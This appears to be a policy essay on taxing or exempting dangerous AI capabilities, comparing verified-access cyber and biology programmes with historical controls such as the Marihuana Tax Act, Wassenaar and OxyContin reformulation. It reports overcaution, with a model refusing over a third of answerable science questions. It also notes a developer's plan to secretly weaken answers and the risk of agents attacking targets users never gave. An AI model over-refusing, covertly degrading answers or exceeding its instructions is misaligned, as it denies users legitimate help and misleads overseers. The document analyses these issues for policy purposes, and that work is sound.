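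According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a set of graduate-level science questions and let the older Opus 4.8 answer the ones it refused. Together they got 93% right. When Vals AI counted the refusals as wrong answers, the score fell to 56%, so Fable 5 had refused more than a third of the questions that Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. As with unlearning, the overall average hides most of the damage, because the same change lowered the score across Vals AI's whole index of tests only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

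On 7 August Anthropic introduced a new classifier that cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. People with questions about symptoms or laboratory results benefited most, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. But requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The remaining 15% of blocks may therefore include much of the most valuable research.

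Opus 5 was a fairly good substitute for those researchers. It did about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated tests of biological risk, though Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger. Researchers can also turn to another company. A laboratory designing a Lassa fever vaccine might get a refusal from one company's model and a full answer from another's. Someone who intends harm might also get an answer this way.

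### How far blocking resembles a tax

Some of these losses come from how blocking works and wouldn't occur if developers removed the skill instead. For example, a model that had never learned to hack could still read a blog post about hacking that a classifier may block. Complaints about absurd refusals are therefore poor evidence about the effects of a tax that led developers to leave skills out of training.

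In other ways, such a tax would harm beneficial uses more than blocking has. Anthropic could undo most of its biology blocks in two months because the knowledge was still in the model, and it can lift the remaining blocks for users it trusts. If it had filtered the knowledge out of the training data, even a trusted vaccine laboratory would have had to wait for further training or a new model.

The closest match is a tax on the service, which a developer could reduce by blocking more requests. Companies already have reasons to block, such as fear of a catastrophe or of government action, but they hold back because blocking annoys customers. A tax would give them another reason to block. In the example with a million requests, a developer that widened its safety margin would save tax on the extra 400 harmful requests it blocked. Its only loss from also blocking 99,000 legitimate requests would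 be whatever those customers stopped spending. It would lose very little revenue from volunteer maintainers and academic biologists.

Developers might also prefer to weaken answers secretly, since users can't complain about a loss they don't notice. Anthropic planned to do this with Fable 5 for some requests about AI development, according to Fortune (2026), and estimated that these requests made up 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it agreed to tell users, according to pharmaphorum. A tax authority would have to look for hidden weakening itself, by comparing the public service with the same model without safeguards.

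Campbell and colleagues recommend that safety tests measure wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers. A tax authority could do this with requests like those from the student competition and similar requests from vaccine and drug researchers. It could then reduce the tax relief of any developer whose service refused too many of them.

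## Verified-access programmes as a model for a defensive exemption

A defensive exemption needs a way to tell defenders from attackers. By late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to do this by checking who a customer is and giving approved customers a model that refuses less. A government could copy much of what they do, but its programme would have the same main weakness, which is that some genuine defenders are hard to verify.

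### One model, two sets of customers

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 by giving Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software. These included launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, which brought the total to roughly 200.

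Since June, Anthropic has sold its strongest model in two forms, Fable for the public and Mythos for approved users. Most customers lose little from Fable's safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2.

A defensive exemption would fit a tax on the service, or a surcharge on each use, much better than a tax on the model. A tax on the model would give Fable and Mythos the same score, whoever their customers were. Under a tax on the service, Fable would owe little, and whether Mythos owed anything would depend on the exemption.

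### Who qualifies for security work

Glasswing's members were a small group. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program takes applications from anyone with a paid plan, and since October it has had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised mock attacks, writing exploits | Mock attacks on power grids or interbank systems |
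| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Main checks | Identity, purpose, account security | Also proof of a real testing team, and background checks on staff | Also a review with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual needs a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm with neither an industry accreditation nor a recent credit for finding a flaw must have a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference or piece of redacted work.

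OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware, and Red is for authorised attacks and exploit writing. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. Red organisations can use a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, but need further approval for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to a small number of customers in November (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

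The difference between the tiers is large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0% of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 2.0% for Blue users and 1.5% for everyone else. Blue therefore offers almost nothing to a volunteer who has to build a difficult exploit to prove that a flaw is real, though it does help with more routine defence.

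GPT-5.6 Cyber, the specialised model, isn't clearly more skilled than GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol did best on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome's V8 engine, under the standard limit on the number of steps. Cyber did better on another test, which involved turning known flaws into working exploits. Much of the benefit of approval is fewer refusals, so a tax on the underlying skill would be nearly the same for both models.

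Individuals also wait longer for the newest models. Blue users get the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest general model, while Red organisations get fewer refusals. Anthropic's Defense Access, by contrast, covers Mythos 5.2 even for individuals.

### Access for biomedical researchers

Biology programmes are newer and narrower. Approval for security work doesn't relax Anthropic's biology safeguards, so a vaccine laboratory has to apply separately to the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says the company was setting up Mythos access for life scientists with the US government and had enrolled its first participants. In September the programme was still invitation-only, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*. By November Anthropic was inviting researchers to apply.

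OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* gives approved users more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocks help with weapons. OpenAI checks the institution's biosafety and security controls and the intended use. Researchers must contact an OpenAI account representative for an application form, which is harder for a small university laboratory that has never had a representative than for a drug company. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* also limits use to research that the customer's institution has authorised. The permitted work includes developing vaccines, diagnostics and treatments.

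### Monitoring, and what is known of abuse

Anthropic requires customers in its security programme to let it store their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default people review what the automated systems flag. Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days. But some organisations are exempt from storage, so monitoring isn't uniform. OpenAI also monitors use, and it forbids approved customers from reselling access or building it into products for outsiders.

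Neither company's description of its programme gives the total number of approved users or the number it has expelled for misuse. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, but the number admitted may differ. We therefore can't estimate leakage from these programmes. The lack of reported abuse is weak evidence that there is none, since a careful impostor would look like any other security firm.

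There have also been mistakes in the other direction. OpenAI apologised for an error that forced some Daybreak users to verify themselves again, with no guarantee of regaining access.

A tax authority would need better figures before it gave up revenue. It could require companies to report admissions, rejections and expulsions, and it could send in test applications with forged credentials to see how many got through. These measures would still miss a real employee of a real firm who misuses an approved account, or an AI agent that attacks a target its user never gave it. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards bring risks from misalignment as well as misuse, and it urges Daybreak customers to have a separate check on risky actions before the agent takes them.

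### Five ways to exempt defensive work

The companies mostly verify users. A tax could instead exempt particular uses or products, refund the tax later, or pay for repairs.

| Form | What the authority must verify | Who is likely to be left out | How an attacker could benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt the user | Identity, profession, account security | Anonymous volunteers, new firms, some foreign laboratories | False credentials, a stolen account, a dishonest employee |
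| Exempt the use | The purpose of each request and permission to test the system | People who can't share their data, researchers testing other people's software | Describing an attack as a test |
| Exempt the product | That customers can get only defensive results | Specialists whose work no product covers | Using reported flaws before anyone repairs them |
| Refund the tax | Records of work already done | Anyone who can't pay first | Fabricated records |
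| Credit each repair | That the flaw was real and the repair works | Incident responders, biologists, anyone whose search finds nothing | Planting flaws in order to repair them |

Exempting users is the easiest option to administer because the authority checks each user only once. The lack of later checks is also its weakness, because everything an approved user does is tax-free.

Exempting uses is more precise in principle, but the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. Technical proof is better than a statement of permission, which proves little. When customers reach Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic has them run a command that shows they administer the account they named. A tax authority could ask for similar proof that a customer controls the system under test. Nobody can give such proof for open-source code, which anyone may copy. Bug bounty hunters, who search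 other companies' software for rewards, would need evidence of permission from each company.

Exempting products avoids most of these checks. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access to a model, where an attacker can try to steer it. The risk is much lower if a customer can only receive a patch or a security alert. Claude Security, which now runs on Mythos, gives customers a list of flaws and suggested repairs but doesn't let them ask the model to write an exploit.

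By approving one such product, a government could reach thousands of small firms and hospitals without examining any of them. The product would still need testing, because an attacker could upload a copy of an open-source program and receive a list of flaws that its maintainers hadn't yet repaired. The government might require the seller to send those findings to the maintainers automatically, though maintainers already have more reports than they can handle.

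Under a refund system, everyone pays the surcharge first, which protects revenue but is hard on people with little cash. Suppose the surcharge is $50 a unit and a volunteer project uses 1,000 units to search its code. The project pays $50,000 and gets it back six months later. At 10% annual interest the delay costs only $2,500, but many volunteer projects don't have $50,000 to pay up front. The refund records would also describe unrepaired flaws, which would give attackers a reason to steal the tax office's files.

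A repair credit pays for repairs instead of effort. In the earlier example, defenders would do the right amount of work if the government taxed everyone $50 a unit and paid defenders $60 a unit. If one unit in 20 leads to a repair, a credit of $1,200 per repair gives the same average reward. The government doesn't have to know whether the recipient is a defender, because a sound repair protects people whoever makes it. Attackers still pay $50 for each unit they use for attacks.

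Someone could abuse the credit by planting a flaw and collecting $1,200 for removing it, or by splitting one repair into five claims. Maintainers might also fix easy flaws and leave the serious ones, so the credit should rise with severity. It should go mostly to the people who write and check repairs, since finding flaws no longer holds open-source projects back.

Both companies already subsidise defenders. Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund offers $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. Anthropic's fund is about as large as the earlier rough estimate of $36 million to clear the backlog of reports. But its credits pay for use of Claude, while most of that $36 million would pay for people's time. A repair credit paid in cash would cover that time better.

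These forms can work together. Approved products could cover ordinary security work, a user-based exemption could cover specialists who need direct access, and repair credits could reach volunteers who don't apply for an exemption.

### How much leakage is tolerable

In the earlier example, each dollar of tax reduces defensive use by 8 units, each worth $10 to outsiders, and attacks by 2 units, each causing $50 of harm.

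Now suppose that a share L of attackers gets into the exempt group. A dollar of tax on that group would prevent 50 × 2L dollars of harm and forgo 10 × 8 dollars of benefit. Charging the group nothing is exactly right when the two are equal:

50 × 2L = 10 × 8, so L = 0.8

If fewer than 80% of attackers gain verified access, the verified group as a whole should receive a subsidy. It should pay tax only if more than 80% do. This assumes that attackers inside the group respond to price as much as those outside it.

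Leakage (L) is the share of attackers who get in, which is different from the share of approved users who are attackers. If ten of a programme's 10,000 users are attackers, they make up only 0.1% of users. But if only 20 attackers wanted the skill in total, leakage is 50%.

A perfect exemption recovers $2,500 of the $2,900 welfare loss in the example, and every 10 percentage points of leakage reduces that recovery by $250. At 80% leakage, the exemption recovers only $500, which is still far more than the $20 that the best single rate recovers.

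Shutting out defenders does much more damage, because those left outside pay the full $50 on work that the government ought to subsidise. The table gives the gain from a $50 tax with an exemption, compared with no tax at all:

| Defensive use left outside the exemption | Attackers inside it | Gain compared with no tax |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $2,500 |
| None | 80% | $500 |
| 10% | None | $1,100 |
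| 10% | 20% | $600 |
| 20% | None | −$300 |
| 50% | None | −$4,500 |

If the exemption misses more than about 18% of defensive use, the $50 tax does worse than no tax, even if the exemption excludes every attacker. The government could lower the rate for everyone who isn't exempt. If half of defensive use weren't exempt, the best rate would be $10, but the gain would be only $300.

Each percentage point of defensive use left outside the exemption costs $140, while each point of leakage costs $25. A stricter check is worth having only if it keeps out at least 5.6 points of attackers for each point of defenders it turns away. These figures are made up for illustration, so the real ratio could be quite different. But volunteers and small firms probably cut back more than others when the price rises, and if so, excluding them costs more per point of use than excluding other defenders.

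### Why biology needs a far lower limit

The 80% limit assumes that an attack does only $50 of harm. In general, the limit is $40 divided by the harm from one attack unit, so it falls to 1% if that harm is $4,000 and to 0.001% if it is $4 million.

For a skill that could help start a pandemic, it makes more sense to count people. Suppose a programme admits 10,000 researchers, and the work that depends on the skill brings outsiders $1 million of benefit per researcher, or $10 billion in total. Suppose also that a single impostor would have a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage that they couldn't have caused without the model. The expected harm from one impostor is then $100 billion, so the programme is worth running only if the chance of admitting one is below 10%. That means an error rate of less than about one in 100,000 applicants.

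A passport and a letter from an employer can't provide that much certainty, because a dishonest scientist can have genuine ones. This is a good reason for OpenAI to keep blocking help with weapons even for approved biologists, so that a dishonest applicant would have to get past the safeguards as well as the identity check. An authority could also approve narrow products, such as a tool that ranks antibody designs for one disease, and refuse to exempt open-ended access.

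A surcharge wouldn't stop such a person, so an exemption in biology is a decision about who may have the skill. A biosafety regulator should make that decision, and the tax office should follow it.

### Volunteers, small firms and laboratories abroad

Anthropic names open-source maintainers among the people its programme is for, and its two-day target for Defense Access is short. But maintainers who work under a pseudonym would have to give a company their passport. Maintainers also have to pay for a plan, and individuals can't get the tier that covers exploit development. New testing firms need past work to qualify for Red Team Access, while older rivals may be using the model to win that work.

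Foreign organisations may be refused access because of their government. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusing an organisation, including the legal environment it operates in and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable, but they could exclude a hospital or national laboratory because of the country it is in, which it can't change.

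In June 2026 the US government temporarily cut off foreign defenders. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, the company suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including American defenders, whom the order didn't mention. Its other models stayed available.

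Organisations in the United States were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed its release to a list of organisations, about 100 of them in the United States, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still working with the government that day to restore Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted by the loss".

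An exemption limited to citizens or domestic companies could fail in the same way, because a seller that can't check a fact about its customers has to treat them all alike. It would also leave domestic users less safe. If a maintainer in Brazil can't afford to fix a flaw in a software library, American banks that use the library still have the flaw.

### Who gains power, and whether defenders need a head start

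Restricted access gives a few companies a skill that others lack, and the chosen companies have commercial interests as well as defensive ones. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell AI services, while CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products. Early access lets them protect the public but also gives them an advantage over smaller rivals. O'Shei (2026) complains in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetting favours companies that can afford expensive compliance, while the open-source projects they depend on lack the budget for it.

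A tax exemption could make this worse. An approved firm would get the skill for $50 a unit less than an unapproved competitor, so it would have good reason to lobby for strict entry rules. Whoever kept the list would also have a lot of power. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion. The government's June order was little more transparent. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the US export-control bureau, told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to. A statutory exemption could do better, with published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal.

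The companies reply that defenders need a head start. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it argued that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people who wouldn't use them safely. OpenAI similarly says that defenders have less and less time to prepare. On this view, opening the model to everyone on the first day would have helped attackers when the most flaws were unrepaired.

The reply is strong for the first few months, when early users such as Mozilla could repair flaws before most attackers could look for them. Those repairs also protect people who never had access to the model. But this head start ends when rival and open-weight models catch up. After that, a strict access list still keeps out defenders, even though attackers can use other models.

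Access therefore ought to widen on a schedule. Anthropic's programme did this, growing from about 50 organisations in April to about 200 in June, and by October individual maintainers could apply to use a Mythos model. A tax exemption could follow a similar timetable, starting with organisations whose software many others rely on and the volunteers who maintain its components. It could end once open-weight models have the skill, since there would then be little reason to tax it.

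## Earlier taxes and controls on goods with harmful and useful uses

Governments have often tried to discourage a product's harmful use without losing its useful ones. They restricted cannabis, hacking tools and dangerous pathogens while trying to keep access for legitimate users, as a defensive exemption would. Manufacturers have also altered industrial alcohol, soft drinks and the painkiller OxyContin to reduce harm, much as a developer might remove a skill from a model.

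### Cannabis at $1 or $100 an ounce

The US Marihuana Tax Act of 1937 taxed each transfer of cannabis at $1 an ounce if the buyer had registered with the tax authorities, and at $100 an ounce (more than $2,000 in today's money) if not (U.S. Congress, 1937). The Senate Finance Committee expected unregistered buyers to be mostly illicit users and wanted the higher rate to stop sales to them. According to 1937 testimony republished by DrugSense, the model was the National Firearms Act, which required a written order form and a $200 tax for each transfer of a gun it covered.

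Medical users paid very little. A doctor who prescribed cannabis owed $1 a year, a pharmacist owed $3, and a patient with a prescription owed nothing. A pharmacist who bought ten ounces in a year would have paid $13, plus up to 2 cents for each order form.

The paperwork and the legal risk were more serious. Buyers had to keep each order form for two years, and doctors who supplied the drug themselves had to record every patient's name and address. Federal and state officers could inspect these records. Anyone could buy a list of the people registered in a district for $1 per hundred names. A violation could bring a $2,000 fine and five years in prison, and a defendant who claimed an exemption had to prove it.

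American doctors hardly used cannabis for decades after it was dropped from the US Pharmacopeia, the standard reference on medicines, in 1942, but the Marihuana Tax Act of 1937 may not have been the main cause. William Woodward, who opposed the bill on behalf of the American Medical Association, acknowledged in 1937 that doctors already seldom used the drug, partly because its effects were unpredictable. Nobody compared cannabis with a similar medicine that wasn't taxed, so we can't separate the effect of the tax from the earlier decline. Woodward also thought that research might still find substantial medical uses. If he was right, the tax may have done the most harm by keeping new treatments from being developed.

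For everyone else the Act worked as a ban. An unregistered buyer who tried to pay the $100 tax would have revealed to the authorities a purchase that state law usually prohibited. In 1969 the Supreme Court held in *Leary v. United States* that the right against self-incrimination protected people who refused to comply, and Congress replaced the Act the following year.

Cannabis differs from AI mainly in demand. By 1937, doctors had other drugs for most of what cannabis treated, whereas demand for AI that finds software flaws is growing each year among cybersecurity defenders. Defenders would probably accept more paperwork than doctors would for a medicine that was going out of use.

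### Export controls on hacking tools

In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to control trade connected with "intrusion software". According to Hinck's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018), Britain and France negotiated this after repressive governments had used Western spyware against dissidents. An export control requires the seller to get a government licence before sending the product abroad, which makes it different from a tax or a ban.

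The agreed definition covered software that evades a device's monitoring or defences and then either extracts data or makes a program follow outside instructions. The members controlled the systems that create, deliver and direct this software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. That technology could include a demonstration exploit that a researcher sends to a foreign company to prove its product has a flaw.

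The US Commerce Department proposed its version of the 2013 controls in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many commenters said the technology control could cripple legitimate research. The department published 32 answers to frequently asked questions, but these provoked more objections. In 2016 it told the industry that it would not implement the controls, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States Update*.

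Other countries had already adopted the Wassenaar controls. In 2015 HP withdrew from Mobile Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Japan, and blamed Japan's version of the rules, Threatpost reported. HP's programme bought every flaw that contestants demonstrated and immediately sent the details to the company that could fix it. An HP research manager said there was no quick and clear way to license these transfers as they happened. HP reportedly spent more than $1 million on legal fees looking into the controls, though it wouldn't confirm the figure. The contest's organiser, Dragos Ruiu, said Wassenaar "stops the good guys and doesn't do diddly to the bad guys". Ruiu had just lost a sponsor, but the complaint that the controls hindered researchers had a lot of support.

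In December 2017 the members narrowed the controls. The technology control no longer applied to sharing information needed to respond to a cyberattack, or to vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or analysing it with them. Hinck points out that legitimate tools used for other purposes could still fall under the broad definition of intrusion software.

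The United States put the revised controls into force in March 2022 and issued a final rule that May, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2022). A new licence exception, called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, lets companies send controlled products to most countries without applying for a licence. It sets tighter limits for some governments and destinations and looser ones for banks, insurers and medical institutions. An exporter can't use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product on a system without the owner's permission.

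The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the new rule to generate 170 licence applications a year. At about half an hour each, they would take 84 hours and cost $2,520 for the whole country. This estimate covers only the time spent filling in forms. HP's reported legal bill under the earlier, broader controls was about 400 times as large, because HP first had to work out what the rules required.

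The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts 320 applications for licences to export cyber-surveillance products in 2024, with 293 approvals and 13 refusals. Only 18 of the applications concerned intrusion software, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. These figures do not include researchers who dropped a project to avoid applying or spyware companies that sold from elsewhere.

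Export controls also leave most domestic work unrestricted. A researcher who wanted to avoid the licensing rules could still help companies at home, but a capability tax would make that work more expensive too.

### Rules on dangerous pathogens

In 1995 a man in Ohio with ties to a white supremacist group ordered plague bacteria by post, using a fake laboratory letterhead. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, recounts that the supplier approved the account and shipped three vials. The supplier became suspicious only when the man phoned to complain about the delay. Police recovered the vials unopened, but no law prohibited him from having them, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

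Starting in 1997, US laboratories had to register before they sent or received the most dangerous pathogens. After anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the rules to anyone who possessed such a pathogen and required background checks. By the end of 2012, the government had approved more than 13,000 people at over 400 facilities.

Dias and colleagues (2010), whose results Morse summarises, measured how many scientific papers each million dollars of research funding produced before and after 2002. A fall might reflect something that affected all of microbiology, such as rising salaries, so they also tracked research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that commonly causes hospital infections but falls outside the rules.

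| Organism | Under the rules? | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Yes | 17 | 3 | 82% |
| Ebola | Yes | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| *Klebsiella* | No | 26 | 17 | 35% |

If research on the regulated organisms had followed the *Klebsiella* trend, a million dollars would have produced about 11 anthrax papers instead of 3 after 2002, and about 9 Ebola papers instead of 6. By that comparison, an anthrax paper cost almost four times as much as expected, and an Ebola paper about one and a half times as much.

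The rules probably don't account for all of this. Unlike most *Klebsiella* research, anthrax and Ebola research can require monkeys and high-containment laboratories, and Morse points out that laboratory animals had become more expensive. Funding for work on these pathogens also surged after the attacks, which may have reduced how much research each dollar bought. Morse helped design the 1997 rules and so has some reason to defend them, but these objections are sound.

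Scientists' accounts suggest that the rules placed a substantial burden on research. *Biosecurity laws hobble research* (Grant) quotes Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, as saying that clearance for a top-security laboratory took about a month in 1998. By the time of the study, new staff waited six to nine months for access to a containment laboratory, though some of the delay came from the army's own rules. Hensley had also spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from a German institute. About 40% of researchers surveyed in 2004 and 2005 said they had used research money to pay for security upgrades. *Opportunity Cost Case Studies* (Berger, 2018) lists abandoned projects and lost training among the possible indirect costs, which counts of published papers don't capture well.

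Even so, the yearly number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose markedly as funding increased, and more institutions took part in the research. New scientists joined the field, although many soon left. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. In a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens.

The benefit of the rules is harder to measure. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, and only one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments, but nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without the rules. A trained person can isolate many of the listed organisms from nature. The anthrax in the 2001 letters apparently came from a federal laboratory, so checks on outsiders wouldn't have stopped that attack. In 2010 President Obama ordered stricter security for the most dangerous agents, partly because critics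 had complained that the same rules applied to every listed agent.

This is an optimistic guide to the effects of a capability tax, because the government raised research budgets while it added the rules, which helped laboratories absorb the cost. Volunteer software maintainers have no comparable source of money.

### Industrial alcohol before and during Prohibition

The ethanol in varnish, dyes and antiseptics is the same substance that people drink. Until 1907, US manufacturers that used it paid the liquor tax of about $2 a gallon, several times what the alcohol cost to make. A 1906 law lifted the tax on denatured alcohol, which is ethanol made unfit to drink. Producers added methanol, which is poisonous, and pyridine, which smells foul. A factory that couldn't work with the standard mixture could use a special one if it got a permit and posted a bond. Industrial use grew several-fold over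 the next decade.

The exemption worked partly because few people had much to gain from cheating. Anyone who wanted a drink could buy legal whisky, so purifying denatured alcohol saved only the tax. Prohibition removed the legal alternative from 1920 to 1933. Bootleggers stole industrial alcohol or obtained it through sham companies, hired chemists to remove the additives, and sold the result as liquor. Deborah Blum, in *The Chemist's War* (2010), cites a Treasury estimate that thieves took about 60 million gallons a year in the mid-1920s.

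The chemists didn't always succeed. Methanol boils at a temperature close to ethanol's, so it is hard to distil out, and a small amount can blind or kill. Blum reports that drinking killed 31 people in New York City over a few days at Christmas 1926. The Treasury then required more poison in 1927, with up to 10% methanol in some mixtures. Blum also repeats an estimate that the policy had killed at least 10,000 people by 1933. That figure is very uncertain because badly made bootleg liquor also contained poisons from other sources.

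Prohibition made purified industrial alcohol more valuable by banning the sale of liquor. Similarly, if a capability tax leads every developer to remove a skill, attackers have fewer models to switch to, but a model with the skill restored becomes more valuable to them. A regulator may therefore underestimate how often attackers will restore a skill if it makes its estimate while other models still have the skill.

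Two differences suggest that restoration would be a bigger problem for AI. Bootleggers had to purify every gallon, whereas one person can restore a downloadable model and share it with everyone. Users of a restored model also have less reason to be careful than drinkers did, because the model mostly harms other people, while badly purified alcohol harmed the drinker.

### Britain's levy on sugary drinks

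Britain taxes soft drinks according to how much sugar they contain. Companies had two years' notice before the levy began in April 2018. The UK government's *Check if your drink is liable for the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* gives these rates:

| Sugar per 100 ml | Levy per litre, April 2018 | Levy per litre, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 g | None | None |
| 5 g to less than 8 g | 18p | 20.8p |
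| 8 g or more | 24p | 27.8p |

Many companies replaced sugar with sweeteners to get below 5 grams per 100 ml. The maker of Irn-Bru, a popular Scottish drink, cut its sugar from 10.3 to 4.7 grams. Coca-Cola left its original recipe at 10.6 grams and pays the higher rate.

Scarborough and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the Announcement and Implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, tracked drinks on supermarket websites. By early 2019, about 15% of the drinks the levy could apply to had more than 5 grams of sugar, compared with an expected 49% without the levy. The UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025) credits the levy with removing almost half the sugar from soft drinks sold in shops. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, estimates that the levy cut intake by about 18 calories per person per day, roughly a teaspoon of sugar.

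The evidence that the levy improved health is weaker than the evidence that it reduced sugar in recipes. Rogers and colleagues (2023) found that obesity among English girls aged 10 and 11 was 1.6 percentage points lower after the levy than earlier trends predicted. They found no similar fall among boys, and that difference is hard to explain.

The sugar levy also made a beneficial use of sugar harder. People with diabetes used Lucozade, a glucose drink, to treat sudden low blood sugar. When its maker cut the glucose by about half in 2017, they needed to drink roughly twice as much for the same effect, and charities and health services had to warn them about the change. A warning was mostly enough because other sources of sugar were cheap and easy to find.

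The levy also gives companies little reason to cut sugar once a drink is below 5 grams. At today's rates, cutting sugar from 5 to 4.9 grams saves 20.8p a litre in tax, but cutting it further saves nothing. HMRC's *Changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2026) describes changes that would lower the threshold to 4.5 grams and end the exemption for milk-based drinks and milk substitutes. The consultation on the draft law closed in September. The lower threshold would apply from January 2028, according to the UK government's *Soft Drinks Industry Levy Review* (2026).

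The reforms would bring another 12% of soft drinks by volume under the levy. Ministers expect companies to change their recipes again, but the IFS expects very little effect on sugar intake. A drink with 4.9 grams of sugar per 100 ml can escape the levy by losing less than half a gram. Food Ingredients First's *UK soft drinks levy extension raises industry concerns over “moving goalposts”* reports the industry's disappointment that the government moved the target after companies had met it. AI developers would make the same complaint if a tax authority lowered its threshold, and developers that expected this might remove more skills at the start.

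The soft drinks levy is better evidence about how companies respond to a tax than about whether removing a skill from an AI model lasts. Anyone can add sugar back to a drink, but most people have no strong reason to, whereas an attacker who needs a skill that a developer has removed does have a reason to restore it.

### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin tablets release the opioid oxycodone over about 12 hours. People who misused the drug often crushed the tablets to get the whole dose at once, then snorted or injected it. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced the tablets with a version that is hard to crush and turns into a gel when wet. Patients who swallowed the new tablets still got the same slow dose, but they lost the prospect of cheaper generics of the old version when the US drug regulator refused to accept them in 2013.

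Deaths involving heroin in the United States rose from about 3,000 in 2010 to about 10,600 in 2014. Two groups of economists attribute much of the increase to the new tablets.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, used a national survey that asked about OxyContin by name to compare states where misuse had been common before 2010 with states where it had been rare. After the 2010 reformulation, misuse fell most and heroin deaths rose most in the states where misuse had been common. They concluded that the new tablets could explain as much as 80% of the roughly threefold rise in heroin deaths. They found less evidence that overdose deaths fell overall.

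Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb the next month. Heroin deaths rose more in places where people had had more access to both heroin and prescription opioids. They estimate that each opioid death the reformulated tablets prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

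At the time, Florida was also closing clinics that prescribed opioids freely, and heroin may have been getting easier to buy. But a nationwide change in the heroin supply wouldn't by itself explain why deaths rose most where people had misused OxyContin. The finding is also more convincing because two different methods support it.

The rule for when removing a skill helps society includes s, the share of harm that moves elsewhere. The OxyContin case shows that s depends on both how many people switch and how dangerous the substitute is. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a drug that kills 1% of them a year, and a new version leads 70% to stop and 30% to switch to a drug that kills 4% a year. Annual deaths rise from 10 to 12 although most people quit, so s is 1.2. When s is above 1, removal increases total harm even if it has no other downside. Something similar could happen if blocked attackers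 moved from a monitored AI service to a downloadable model that nobody monitors.

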